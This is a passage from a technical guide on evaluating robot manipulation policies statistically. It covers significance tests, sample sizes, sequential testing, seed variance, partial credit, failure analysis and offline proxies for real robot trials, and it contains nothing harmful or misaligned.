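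If one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts and another in 14 of 20, that is weak evidence that the first policy is better. *Fisher's exact test* calculates how often a gap at least that large would occur by chance if the two policies were equally good. It takes the 32 successes in the 40 rollouts and considers every way they could be divided between the policies at random. In about 24% of these arrangements, the gap is four or more in either direction, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

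A standard approximation gives the number of rollouts per policy needed to detect a real gap four times out of five, with a two-sided 5% test:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| True success rates | Rollouts per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 70% and 90% | 59 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |

The number of rollouts needed depends on the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many. The last row corresponds to the top of the LIBERO leaderboard, where even a comparison with the full 2,000 rollouts would often fail to detect a real one-point difference.

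Cowling measured this noise on the ball-and-basket task by testing the same trained model in two blocks of ten rollouts. The two blocks differed by two successes on average, close to the 1.8 that chance predicts for a policy that succeeds half the time. A difference of 20 percentage points between two blocks of ten therefore means very little.

### A lower bound for a new environment

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound on a policy's success rate in an unfamiliar environment. The Clopper–Pearson bound is too cautious because successes come in whole numbers, so no cut-off gives an error rate of exactly 5%. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which fills the gaps between whole numbers and makes the confidence exactly 95%. Among bounds with that guarantee, theirs underestimates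 the true rate by the least on average.

For ten successes in ten trials, the bound is the p that solves (1 − U)p¹⁰ = 0.05. It is 74% when U = 0, which is the Clopper–Pearson value, 79% when U = 0.5, and 100% when U is above 0.95. Two evaluators with identical results can therefore report different bounds, and one in twenty of those who see a perfect score would report that the robot never fails. The guarantee still holds, because it allows the bound to be wrong 5% of the time, but Clopper–Pearson is easier to defend in a published report.

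The method is more useful for planning a test, because an evaluator can choose any two of confidence, tightness and number of rollouts and calculate the third. Vincent and colleagues measure tightness by how far the bound falls below the true success rate on average, in the worst case over all true rates. With 50 rollouts and 95% confidence, this average shortfall is at most 11.8 percentage points.

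#### Bounding a whole distribution

Some tests give each rollout a numerical score, such as the reward it collected, and an average can hide a few very bad rollouts. Vincent and colleagues therefore bound the whole distribution of scores. Let F(x) be the true probability that a rollout scores x or less, and Fₙ(x) the share of the n test rollouts that did. Then, with 95% confidence,

F(x) ≤ Fₙ(x) + ε, for every x at once,

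where ε depends only on n and the confidence level. For 40 rollouts ε is about 0.19. If 10% of the test rollouts scored below some threshold, the evaluator can claim that at most about 29% of future ones will. When the only scores are success and failure, an upper bound on F amounts to a lower bound on the success rate.

#### What the experiments showed

To check the bounds, the researchers took five simulated tasks, each with its own diffusion policy, and changed the colours of objects, walls or floors. They estimated the true performance from 1,000 rollouts, then computed 100 separate bounds from 40 rollouts each. The bounds on the success rate held in 90 to 97 of the 100 cases, depending on the task. Unadjusted averages were too optimistic about half the time, as expected of an unbiased estimate. The colour changes reduced performance substantially on two tasks and only slightly on the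 other three, for no obvious reason.

On a real robot, a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts when the scene contained a second red object and in 38 of 50 when it did not. The 95% lower bounds on the success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%, respectively. Someone who needs a 60% success rate could use the policy in the scene without the second red object, but not in the scene with it.

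They also applied the method to published results for two other policies, RT-2 and VC-1, in three settings. They computed a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1, each with 97.5% confidence so that both would hold together with 95% confidence. RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound in all three settings, so RT-2 was the better policy.

#### What "generalizable" means here

In this paper, a policy generalises to the extent that it succeeds in an environment that differs from its training environment. The evaluator picks that environment and draws rollouts from it, and the bound holds only there. In the ice-pouring test, the lower bound was 64% in one scene, but the observed success rate was 8% in another that differed by one red object.

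The formula also assumes independent rollouts from a fixed distribution, and repeated rollouts at a few placements don't meet that condition. Suppose an evaluator runs ten rollouts at each of five placements, all 50 succeed, and the policy always does the same thing at a given placement. The formula gives a lower bound of 94% for 50 out of 50, but the test contains only five independent results about the workspace, and five out of five gives 55%. The 94% bound applies only to those five placements. To support a claim about the whole workspace, the evaluator should draw a new placement for each rollout.

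### Paired trials

When two policies start from the same set of states, the evaluator can compare them state by state. A state from which both succeed or both fail doesn't help show which policy is better. If the policies are equally good, each remaining state is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose policy A solves 45 of 50 starting states and policy B solves 38. With different starting states for each policy, Fisher's test gives p = 0.11. With the same ones, the answer depends on how the failures overlap:

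| States only A solved | States only B solved | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.14 |

All three rows have the same success rates, 90% and 76%, so someone who reads only those rates can't tell which row applies. Pairing helps most when some starting states are hard for every policy, because the difficulty of the state then cancels out.

### Why stopping early needs a special test

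An ordinary 5% significance test limits false alarms to 5% only if the evaluator runs it once, after a number of rollouts chosen in advance. Because results arrive one at a time, evaluators are tempted to test as they go and stop when the difference becomes significant. If an evaluator tests two equally good policies at five evenly spaced points, the probability that at least one test finds a significant difference is about 14%. With 20 tests it is about 25%. Running another ten rollouts because the first batch was "almost significant" also raises the false alarm rate.

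Snyder and colleagues built a sequential test, STEP, that allows a check after every pair of rollouts. The evaluator sets the allowed error rate and the largest number of rollouts they could run. STEP divides the error rate evenly among the checks, so with a 5% limit and at most 50 rollouts per policy, each check can use up 0.1 percentage points. Before the test starts, a program works out which pairs of success counts are extreme enough to stop at each check without exceeding the error limit, whatever success rate the two policies share. During the test, the evaluator looks up the current counts and either stops or continues.

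| Comparison | Success rates | Rollouts run per policy | Rollouts STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, shorter and longer training | 56%, 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, new and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate, distractors in 40% and 20% of trials | 59%, 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68%, 76% | 100 | No decision |
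| Eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40%, 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0%, 3% | 500 | 225 |

The two simulated rows compare a small and a larger version of Octo, an open-source diffusion policy, at a stricter 1% error rate. Raising the maximum number of rollouts adds few to the number actually run. When Snyder and colleagues raised the towel test's maximum from 50 to 500, STEP stopped after 23 rollouts instead of 19.

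The carrot tests are closer to the comparisons that most papers report. After 100 rollouts per policy, they still couldn't resolve gaps of eight and nine percentage points. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if the true rates equalled the observed ones, a confident answer would need about 500 rollouts, ten times the usual number. An undecided test doesn't show that the policies are equally good, or that the distractors were harmless.

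Stopping a test early also tends to exaggerate the measured gap between policies, because the test stops when the gap happens to look large. The error guarantee doesn't cover this bias. An evaluator who needs to know how much better a policy is, and not only which is better, should keep running trials.

### The Toyota Research Institute protocol

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) tests whether fine-tuning a large behaviour model on a task works better than training a policy on that task from scratch. A *large behaviour model* is a single policy trained on many tasks, in this case with about 1,700 hours of demonstrations.

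They ran 50 real rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition, and 200 in simulation. The total came to 1,800 real rollouts and over 47,000 simulated ones. On the real robots:

- The person running the test did not know which policy was in control.
- For each starting arrangement, every policy ran once, in random order, before the next arrangement. A change in the light during the day would therefore affect all policies about equally.
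- To reset the scene, the tester matched the live camera image to a stored picture of the arrangement.

The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, because two policies that both score 98% or 2% are difficult to tell apart. When they compared several policies on a task, they tightened the threshold for each pair to keep the chance of any false difference at 5%. With three policies, each of the three pairwise tests has to pass at 1.7%. They did not correct for the number of tasks, so 16 tasks with no real differences would produce up to 0.8 false differences on average, counting all the pairs.

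Even with 200 rollouts per policy, most single-task comparisons were inconclusive. On the 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, under normal conditions, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on three and worse on one. When the researchers pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned model was clearly better. Pooling gives a larger sample without more rollouts, as long as the claim is about the average over those tasks. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise, because many of the effects in this study were only detectable with larger samples than usual.

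The study also measured scoring mistakes. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them. Cowling checked the ball task's labels against the recordings and found a similar error rate, with 27 wrong labels in 1,340. More rollouts don't reduce this kind of error, so if 2% of labels are wrong, no number of rollouts can establish a 99% success rate until someone checks the labels.

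### How many published records are significant

In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported LIBERO results. If each had tested a policy exactly as good as the previous best, about four would have shown a significant improvement at the 5% level by chance. Jiang and colleagues checked how many claimed records beat the previous best by more than chance could explain.

Most papers publish only an average, and the paired example above shows that the same two averages can be significant or not, depending on which rollouts failed. Jiang and colleagues solved this by working out the extremes. For each pair of published averages, they considered every table of individual successes and failures that could have produced them, and derived two cutoffs:

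- If the gap is below the *feasibility* cutoff, it would not be significant even in the most favourable case, where the new policy solves everything the old one did and a few more.
- If the gap reaches the *guarantee* cutoff, it is significant even in the least favourable case, where the two policies fail on entirely different starting states.

Average success rates can't settle the question when the gain falls between the two cutoffs. For one LIBERO suite of 500 rollouts, the formulas put the feasibility cutoff at three extra successes, or 0.6 points. The guarantee cutoff depends on the old policy's success rate. If that was 97%, the new policy needs 98.6%, and if it was 99%, the new policy needs 100%.

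| Benchmark | Claimed records that are provably significant |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The other 80% of LIBERO records are not necessarily false. Many could turn out to be significant if their developers published the result of each rollout. Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks require this. The figures for RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 are higher partly because those benchmarks have fewer results, which leaves larger gaps between records.

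The audit is also lenient in some ways. It uses each paper's own choice of previous best, which may not be the highest score published by then. Its formula is an approximation that works poorly for very small counts. If the new policy solves three states that the old one fails, and the old one solves none that the new one fails, the result passes the formula's one-sided 5% test, but an exact calculation gives p = 0.125.

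Rerunning the old policy is better than relying on its published score, but a rerun won't reproduce the original exactly. Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO with the same starting states and random seeds on two machines with the same graphics card and different processors. The simulations diverged in all ten tasks, and in five of them the difference reached the camera images and the robot's actions. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated 50 policies three times each on the same 1,150 episodes and seeds. The highest and lowest of a policy's three scores typically differed by 1.4 points, and in one case by 4.1.

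### Variation between training runs

Everything so far concerns one trained model. Training again on the same demonstrations produces a different policy, because the initial weights, the order of the data and the added noise are random. Toyota's researchers list this as a limitation of their study. Their intervals describe only the models they tested, and repeating the training often enough to include this variation would have been very expensive.

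Results can vary widely between training seeds. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. In ten rollouts of each policy, the arm started moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. Across all the dataset sizes, the differences between seeds were statistically significant for SmolVLA (p = 0.04) but not for ACT (p = 0.11).

Variation between training runs can also look like the effect of a new method. Cowling compared two diffusion policies trained with a technique that averages the network's weights over the course of training with two trained without it. The arm started in 12 of 20 rollouts with the technique and 2 of 20 without it (p = 0.002). This is good evidence that these particular models differ, but Cowling does not attribute the difference to the technique, because two training runs on each side are too few to rule out luck in training.

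Other results vary less between training runs. *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of image encoders for robots, trained policies with four encoders three times each on RoboCasa. Success rates for the most variable encoder ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%, and the encoders ranked in the same order every time. *WorldToken* covers 25 model configurations with two training runs each. The success rates of the two runs typically differed by 1.7% of their mean, but by 24.8% in the worst case.

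When each model gets few rollouts, it's easy to confuse differences between training runs with chance in the evaluation. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), three training runs on a simulated task, picking up and placing a cylinder, reached success rates of 85%, 82.5% and 92.5%. Each rate comes from 40 rollouts, so the runs differ by at most four successes, which chance in the evaluation alone could explain. The paper points out that a Wilson interval covers only variation from the evaluation, not from training.

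Suppose the true success rates of repeated training runs have a standard deviation of τ around their mean. With R runs and n rollouts of each, the standard error of the estimated mean is about

√(τ²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rn)).

If the average success rate p is 0.8 and success rates vary between trained models with a standard deviation τ of 5 points, testing one model with 1,000 rollouts gives a standard error of 5.2 points. Unlimited rollouts would only reduce it to 5. Testing five models with 200 rollouts each reduces it to 2.6 points with the same total number of rollouts, but requires five times as much training.

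Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A factory that will install one trained model needs to know how well that model works, and can ignore how other runs would have turned out. A paper that claims one training method is better than another needs several runs of each.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often report the one that scored highest. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 50 rollouts, the best will score about 88% on average, purely by luck. With 500 rollouts each, the best will still average nearly 83%.

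LIBERO has no separate set of starting states for choosing a checkpoint, so developers who choose one by its score use the test states. The probe gained 2.5 points on average this way, more than the margin of many claimed records. Part of that gain may be real, since some checkpoints are better than others, but the test scores don't show how much of it is luck.

Running the chosen checkpoint again on the same starting states won't remove the bias, because many of the lucky successes will repeat. The evaluator should either decide in advance to report the last checkpoint, or choose one using some starting states and report its success rate on new ones.

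## What to record besides success and failure

More rollouts make a success rate more precise, but each rollout still contributes only a yes or a no. Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a drawer and close the drawer. It fails if it never moves, puts a bowl in the drawer instead, or leaves the drawer open by a centimetre, and it succeeds even if it breaks a glass on the way.

Extra measures can tell these rollouts apart. Some also help distinguish recall from adaptation, while others only describe how well the robot performed the task.

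| Measure | What it adds | Evidence about recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the end of the rollout | Whether the result lasted | No |
| Partial credit | How far the robot got | Only when the scene has changed |
| Object moved, or task completed instead | Whether the robot did something else | Yes |
| Failure categories | What went wrong | Sometimes |
| Recovery after a disturbance | Whether the robot responds to a change | Yes |
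| Smoothness, time, damage | How well the robot moved | No |

### What counts as a success

Many success tests pass a rollout if the goal holds at any one moment. In *OpenRUA* (2026), for example, the evaluator checks the goal at every simulation step and still counts the rollout as a success if the state later changes.

*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) separates three measures for a robot that has to bring a cube to a target. *Transient success* means that the cube reached the target at some point, and *success* means that it was there at the end. *Mean momentary success* is the share of time steps it spent there. In a rollout of 100 steps, the measures could come out like this:

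| What the cube does | Transient success | Success | Mean momentary success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides through the target in steps 41–45 | Yes | No | 5% |
| Arrives at step 81 and stays | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Arrives at step 31 and stays | Yes | Yes | 70% |

Unlike transient success, mean momentary success distinguishes an accidental success from a finished task. But it also gives faster rollouts higher scores, so the last two rollouts get very different scores for the same result.

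Success at the end is usually the best choice, but demonstrations typically stop when the task is complete, so a cloned policy has no data on what to do next and may pick the object up again. One solution is to stop the policy when the goal is first met, let the scene settle and check again. In most of its tasks, *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) allows 60 control steps for settling before it checks the goal.

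A test can also pass a policy that does the task the wrong way. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MetaFine, a simulated benchmark for tasks such as grasping a bottle by its cap, and scored the same rollouts under two rules. The loose rule, like conventional benchmarks, accepted any stable grasp or successful actuation. The strict rule required contact with the named part or motion in the named direction. Each cell gives the loose score, then the strict one. DP3 is a diffusion policy that uses 3D point clouds instead of images.

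| Task | ACT | DP3 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a part | 87 → 49% | 95 → 75% | 92 → 80% | 73 → 37% |
| Press a part | 79 → 63% | 82 → 63% | 84 → 68% | 76 → 59% |
| Slide | 32 → 8% | 27 → 5% | 49 → 22% | 43 → 18% |
| Rotate | 14 → 0% | 11 → 0% | 40 → 10% | 37 → 12% |

The strict rule lowered scores by between 11 and 38 percentage points. On grasping, DP3 scored higher than π0.5 under the loose rule but lower under the strict one. Xu and colleagues report a larger headline figure, an inflation of up to 70%, but it also includes the effect of changes in lighting and camera position, so the table is a better estimate of the effect of the scoring rule alone.

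Newer policies can meet strict tests. The winners of a MetaFine competition in October fine-tuned a separate π0.5 policy for each of five tasks and scored 96.66 out of 100, according to *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026). They used the benchmark's scores to choose which demonstrations to inspect and revise, so the result is weaker evidence of performance on tasks they hadn't tuned for.

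The automatic success checks used in simulated tests can be wrong, and *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of these checks, notes that benchmarks seldom report how often. Watching a sample of the recorded successes is an easy way to find out.

### Partial credit

Partial credit scores a rollout by the share of subtasks the robot completed. If the robot completes four, three and zero subtasks in three rollouts of a task with four subtasks, its average partial credit is 7/12, or 58%, while its success rate is 33%.

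These scores can settle a comparison with fewer rollouts. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, an unrelated paper with the same main title, developed a sequential test called N-SCORE that accepts any score between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Start with an evidence value X = 1.
2. Run the old and new policies once each and score them r₀ and r₁.
3. Multiply X by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1.
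4. Stop and conclude that the new policy is better if X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. Otherwise run another pair, up to a fixed limit.

If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check X after every pair without raising the false alarm rate.

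Suppose a task has six parts and neither policy finishes it, but the old one always completes two parts and the new one four. With ξ = 1, each pair multiplies X by 4/3, so X passes 20 after 11 pairs. With yes/no scores, both policies get 0 every time, so X stays at 1.

A large ξ is risky. With ξ = 1, a single pair in which the old policy scores 1 and the new one scores 0 sets X to zero permanently, while ξ = 0.5 would only halve it. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as the test proceeds, using only the results of earlier pairs.

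Snyder and colleagues applied the test to rollouts from the Toyota study, comparing the fine-tuned large model with policies trained from scratch. The rubrics had six to eight equally weighted parts. The table shows how many rollouts per policy it took for this test and STEP, the earlier sequential test for yes/no outcomes, to reach a decision.

| Task | N-SCORE, partial credit | STEP, yes/no |
|---|---|---|
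| Dumping vegetables (simulated) | 38 | 154 |
| Putting away a container (simulated) | 33 | 169 |
| Putting away fruit (simulated) | 10 | 40 |
| Separating fruit (simulated) | 18 | 77 |
| Turning an object upside down (simulated) | None in 200 | None in 200 |
| Cutting an apple (real) | 29 | None in 50 |
| Cleaning up litter (real) | 36 | None in 50 |
| Clearing a counter (real) | 16 | 23 |
| Setting up breakfast (real) | 12 | 15 |
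| Fitting a bike rotor (real) | None in 50 | None in 50 |

In simulation, evaluation with partial credit took 598 rollouts in total, 70% fewer than the 2,000 of a fixed-size test and 53% fewer than STEP's 1,280. The reduction was smaller on real robots, where saving rollouts matters most. With partial credit, the evaluation there took 286 rollouts, 43% fewer than the fixed 500 and 24% fewer than STEP's 376.

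Most of this gain comes from the rubric, not from N-SCORE. An older sequential method, applied to the same partial scores, needed 604 simulated and 260 real rollouts. On yes/no outcomes, N-SCORE was slower than STEP.

Partial credit also measures something different from success rate. In the apple test, it showed that the fine-tuned model gets further, but not that it finishes more often. The two measures can even rank policies in opposite orders. A policy that always completes exactly two of four parts averages 50% partial credit with a success rate of zero, while one that finishes 40% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing scores 40% on both. *Mind2Act World* (2026) reports both numbers, so a high partial score beside a low success rate shows that a policy does parts of the task but often misses a requirement.

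### Whether the robot did a different task

A robot that puts the wrong fruit on the plate has a different problem from one that can't pick up fruit. The *MESA* team separates them with a *language-following rate*:

L = S / (S + D).

S is the share of rollouts that complete the instructed task, and D is the share that complete another task possible in the same scene. L is therefore the share of completed tasks that were the right one. *MESA* gives S and L for each test set, and the formula then gives D. For π0.5 with one arm:

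| | Right task (S) | L | Wrong task (D) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 62.8% | 87.6% | 9% | 28% |
| New object categories | 26.4% | 44.1% | 33% | 40% |

Success fell by 36 points on new categories, and about 25 of those points came from the arm doing the wrong task. It could often still pick something up and place it, but it chose the wrong thing, so more grasping practice would do little to help.

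The wrong objects a policy picks are also informative. π0.5 tended to confuse things that look alike, such as peaches and tomatoes with apples. The diffusion policy's mistakes were spread more evenly across objects, as if it were grabbing at random.

L excludes rollouts in which the policy completes no task, so a policy that succeeds once in 100 rollouts and completes nothing in the other 99 has an L of 100%. L also needs a baseline, because a policy that ignores the instruction in a scene with two equally easy tasks would score about 50%.

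Logging which object the robot moved also gives information about unfinished attempts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *ManipScope* for 12 policies trained on RoboTwin 2.0, in 11 new scenes where the robot had to pick out one object. In 84.6% of the 9,587 failures, the robot moved a wrong object by more than 5 cm. It moved only the right one in 3.0% and nothing in 12.4%. In two of the scenes, the policies succeeded less than 10% of the time but failed in different ways. The robot moved only a wrong object in 72% of failures in one scene, and moved nothing in 60% of failures in the other.

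Li and colleagues then ran each starting state several times, naming a different target each time. Ten of the policies followed every instruction from only 39 of 1,000 states (3.9%). From 68% of the states, the policies moved the same object whatever the instruction. A program that picked at random would follow every instruction from 16% of states, and an agent based on GPT-6 did so from 44 of 50 (88%).

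On three of the original training tasks, the preferred object was the one handled first in the demonstrations. This is good evidence of recall, although Li and colleagues did not retrain the policies on a different order to confirm the cause. The preference also can't show whether a policy misread the scene or disregarded the instruction.

The definition of "chose" matters. In a separate set of trials, the robot touched a wrong object first in 21 successful rollouts, but in 15 of them that object moved less than 5 cm. If first contact defined the choice, those 15 brushes would have counted as choices.

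### How the robot failed

When the stages of a task have a fixed order, a program can often identify the stage where a rollout failed. On MetaFine's peg-in-hole task, five VLAs succeeded in 0–3% of rollouts, but scoring each stage shows differences between them. OpenVLA-OFT grasped the peg in 47% of rollouts, aligned it in 19% and inserted it in 3%, so it aligned the peg after about 40% of its grasps. π0.5 grasped the peg in 39% but never aligned it.

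This result led Xu and colleagues to suspect that π0.5's image encoder lost fine spatial detail, so they replaced it and kept the pretrained language backbone and the action-generating part frozen. Grasping rose to 67% and alignment to 32%.

Stage scores are harder to interpret when a robot can skip a stage. In a sorting task, π0.5 put the green cube in its box in only 4% of rollouts but grasped the other cubes, the next stage, in 24%. Dividing the second rate by the first would give a meaningless 600%.

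People can recognise failures that no program was written to detect. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, asked eight robotics experts to review 500 videos of a policy doing simulated household chores. The policy, RLC, had won a 2025 competition on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of such chores. The researchers grouped the causes of failure into ten categories, including failed grasps, collisions, poor navigation, doing steps in the wrong order and confusing two tasks.

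Failed grasps were the most common problem, often with flat objects such as books that the robot first had to slide to the edge of a table. Task confusion bears most directly on recall. The robot put a chicken on a shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge, which suggests it was running part of one learned task inside another.

Counts like these depend on the counting rule. When Rasouli and colleagues counted each type of failure at most once per task, collisions were more common than errors in the order of steps. When they counted every occurrence, step-order errors were more common. They also divided the videos among the experts, so the counts don't show how often two experts would have agreed. Having two people label the same sample would measure this. The category list should also include rollouts in which the arm never starts moving, because they contain no evidence about aim or grasping.

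### Recovery after a disturbance

To test whether a policy reacts to change, an evaluator can disturb the scene during a rollout, for example by moving the cup while the arm is reaching for it. A robot that replays one recorded motion will close its gripper where the cup used to be. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) reports that VLAs behave this way and keep following memorised trajectories in unfamiliar scenes.

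*MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in which things go wrong, reports how much of its success an agent retains under disturbance. A simple version of this measure divides the success rate with the disturbance by the rate without it. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time normally and 45% when the cup moves, its retention is 50%.

A weak policy can have high retention. If a disturbance lowers a policy's success rate from 40% to 30%, its retention is 75%, but it succeeds less often after the disturbance than the first policy does. The evaluator should report both success rates beside the ratio.

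The timing of the disturbance also matters, because the policy gets no new observations while the robot executes an action chunk. If the cup moves just after an observation, the arm may reach the old position before the policy can react, though the same policy may cope easily if the cup moves just before one. The evaluator should either disturb the scene at a fixed point in the action chunk or randomise the timing and run enough rollouts to average over it.

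A policy that recovers is not blindly replaying a demonstration, but it may still be recalling memorised actions one chunk at a time. A stronger test is to move the cup to a position midway between those in the demonstrations, or to knock it out of the gripper if no demonstration contains a dropped cup. Failure after the cup is knocked away may only show that the demonstrations lacked recoveries.

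### Quality and safety of the path

MetaFine measures smoothness as

exp(−average of ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖),

where a_t is the action at step t. If consecutive actions differ by 0.1 on average, the score is 0.90, and if they differ by 0.2 it is 0.82. A robot that repeats the same action at every step scores 1.

The score depends on how often the robot receives commands. Doubling the rate roughly halves the change between commands, which would raise a score of 0.82 to 0.90 for the same path. MetaFine records each policy at that policy's own rate, so its comparisons between policies are unreliable.

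Xu and colleagues point to a policy that scored 0.90 for smoothness on the rotation task but succeeded only 10% of the time, and conclude that it moved fluidly in the wrong place. However, they report no smoothness score where no rollout succeeded, which suggests that they computed the score from successful rollouts only. If so, the 0.90 doesn't describe the 90% of rollouts that failed.

Completion time is useful for comparing policies that succeed about equally often, but including failures in the average can mislead. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026) counts each failure as twice the policy's average successful time. A policy that succeeds in 50% of trials, taking 10 seconds on average when it does, gets 15 seconds. One that succeeds in 90% of trials, taking 14 seconds, gets 15.4 and so looks worse. The measure is undefined for a policy that never succeeds.

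Rasouli and colleagues propose two safety scores for household tasks. The standard partial score on BEHAVIOR-1K, Q, is the share of goals satisfied at the end, regardless of how the robot got there. Their first score, sQ, gives no credit for a goal if the robot dropped or mishandled a fragile object or left something like a bottle tilted by more than 30°. In one example, the robot put three appliances in a cabinet but didn't close the door, so Q = 3/4. It had dropped one of the appliances, a mixer, so sQ = 2/4.

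The second, seQ, adds a goal for each supporting object, such as a chopping board, that the robot should leave safely in place. If a robot meets four of its six original goals, keeps a box in place but drops a chopping board, seQ = (4 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.625.

Across 20 tasks, switching from Q to sQ lowered RLC's average score from 0.256 to 0.239 and runner-up Comet's from 0.192 to 0.173. These drops were small, probably because the robots often failed before they could do much damage. The drops were larger on the kitchen task, where RLC's score fell from 0.275 to 0.175 and Comet's from 0.200 to 0.050.

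seQ has a serious flaw, because it rewards doing nothing. On a cabbage-cooking task, RLC met none of the goals but scored 0.389 for the supporting objects it left alone. A robot that never moved would have scored 0.556. Counting violations separately avoids this problem, especially if the report gives them for successful rollouts, where a motionless robot can't appear.

For some tasks, the success test itself should check for damage. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) counts a jelly-handling rollout as a success only if the robot lifts, returns and releases the jelly without damaging it.

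None of these measures distinguishes a robot that replays a demonstration from one that adapts to the scene. A robot that copies a careful expert exactly will be as smooth, quick and gentle as the expert, at least while nothing in the scene moves.

### What the extra measures cost

Rubrics save robot time but add labelling time. Filling in a seven-part rubric for each of the 286 real rollouts in Snyder and colleagues' comparison would require a person to make about 2,000 judgements, compared with 376 for the yes/no test. This is worthwhile when each rollout takes several minutes to set up, but not when resetting the scene takes seconds.

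The weights in a combined score are often arbitrary and can be hard to see. The MetaFine competition averaged three scores, for perception, understanding and behaviour. According to *FineCraft* (2026), a report on one of the entries, the competition reused the understanding results as the behaviour score on three of the five tasks, so understanding counted twice. On those tasks, a policy with 0.9 for perception and 0.6 for understanding would score 0.70, while one with those scores swapped would score 0.80.

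More measures also give a developer more chances to find a flattering one. If two policies differ only by chance, comparing them on ten independent measures at the 5% level gives a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of finding at least one significant difference. Developers can guard against this by choosing the main measure, the weights and the thresholds before the first rollout, and by reporting the success rate whatever the results on the other measures.

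Saving the raw record of each rollout takes less work than choosing every measure in advance. If the record includes video, the robot's actions and, where available, contact forces and object positions, another researcher can apply a stricter success test or check which object moved first without running the robot again.

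## When offline error, simulation or a world model can replace robot trials

Every measure described so far requires running the policy on a robot. As *X2Real* (2026) points out, each trial needs a robot and often a person to set up the scene, reset it, watch for danger and judge the result. Cowling had 82 trained checkpoints to compare on the ball-and-basket task. Giving each one 59 rollouts, enough to tell a 70% success rate from a 90% one, would take 4,838 rollouts, or about 240 hours at three minutes per rollout.

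Instead of running robot trials, evaluators can compare a policy's actions with recorded demonstrations, run the policy in a physics simulator, or run it in a *world model*, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. A substitute is useful if it ranks policies in the same order as real trials. To support a claim about generalisation, it must also do so under conditions that differ from training.

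### Measuring agreement with real trials

An evaluator can plot each policy's predicted success rate against its real one. *Pearson's r* is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear trend. *Spearman's ρ* is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. Lower action error should mean higher success, so if action error ranked the policies perfectly, ρ would be −1.

Neither number shows how much real performance would be lost by relying on a wrong ranking. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced the SIMPLER simulator, therefore also reports the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, the evaluator finds every other policy that the substitute ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate between the policy and any of these. The MMRV is the average of these values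 over all the policies.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of robot trials. A substitute that swaps the ranks of the last two has an MMRV of (0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.3 percentage points (0.033). One that ranks the best policy last has an MMRV of (25 + 20 + 25)/3 = 23.3 points (0.233).

### Action error on held-out demonstrations

Cowling used the 25 held-out demonstrations to calculate each checkpoint's *action error*, the average distance between its predicted actions and the expert's, and compared the errors with the results of 930 real rollouts.

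For each policy, checkpoints with lower offline error succeeded more often, but training on more demonstrations both lowers the error and raises the success rate. To test whether the error helped predict success once training-set size was known, Cowling simulated results in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on the size of its training set. The last column below compares only checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations.

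| Policy | Error and success (ρ) | Expected from dataset size alone | Same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, edited recordings | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, unedited recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The first two columns nearly match, so the number of demonstrations would have predicted success about as well. The last column is weaker evidence because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, which leaves about 15 points of uncertainty either way and could hide a modest relationship.

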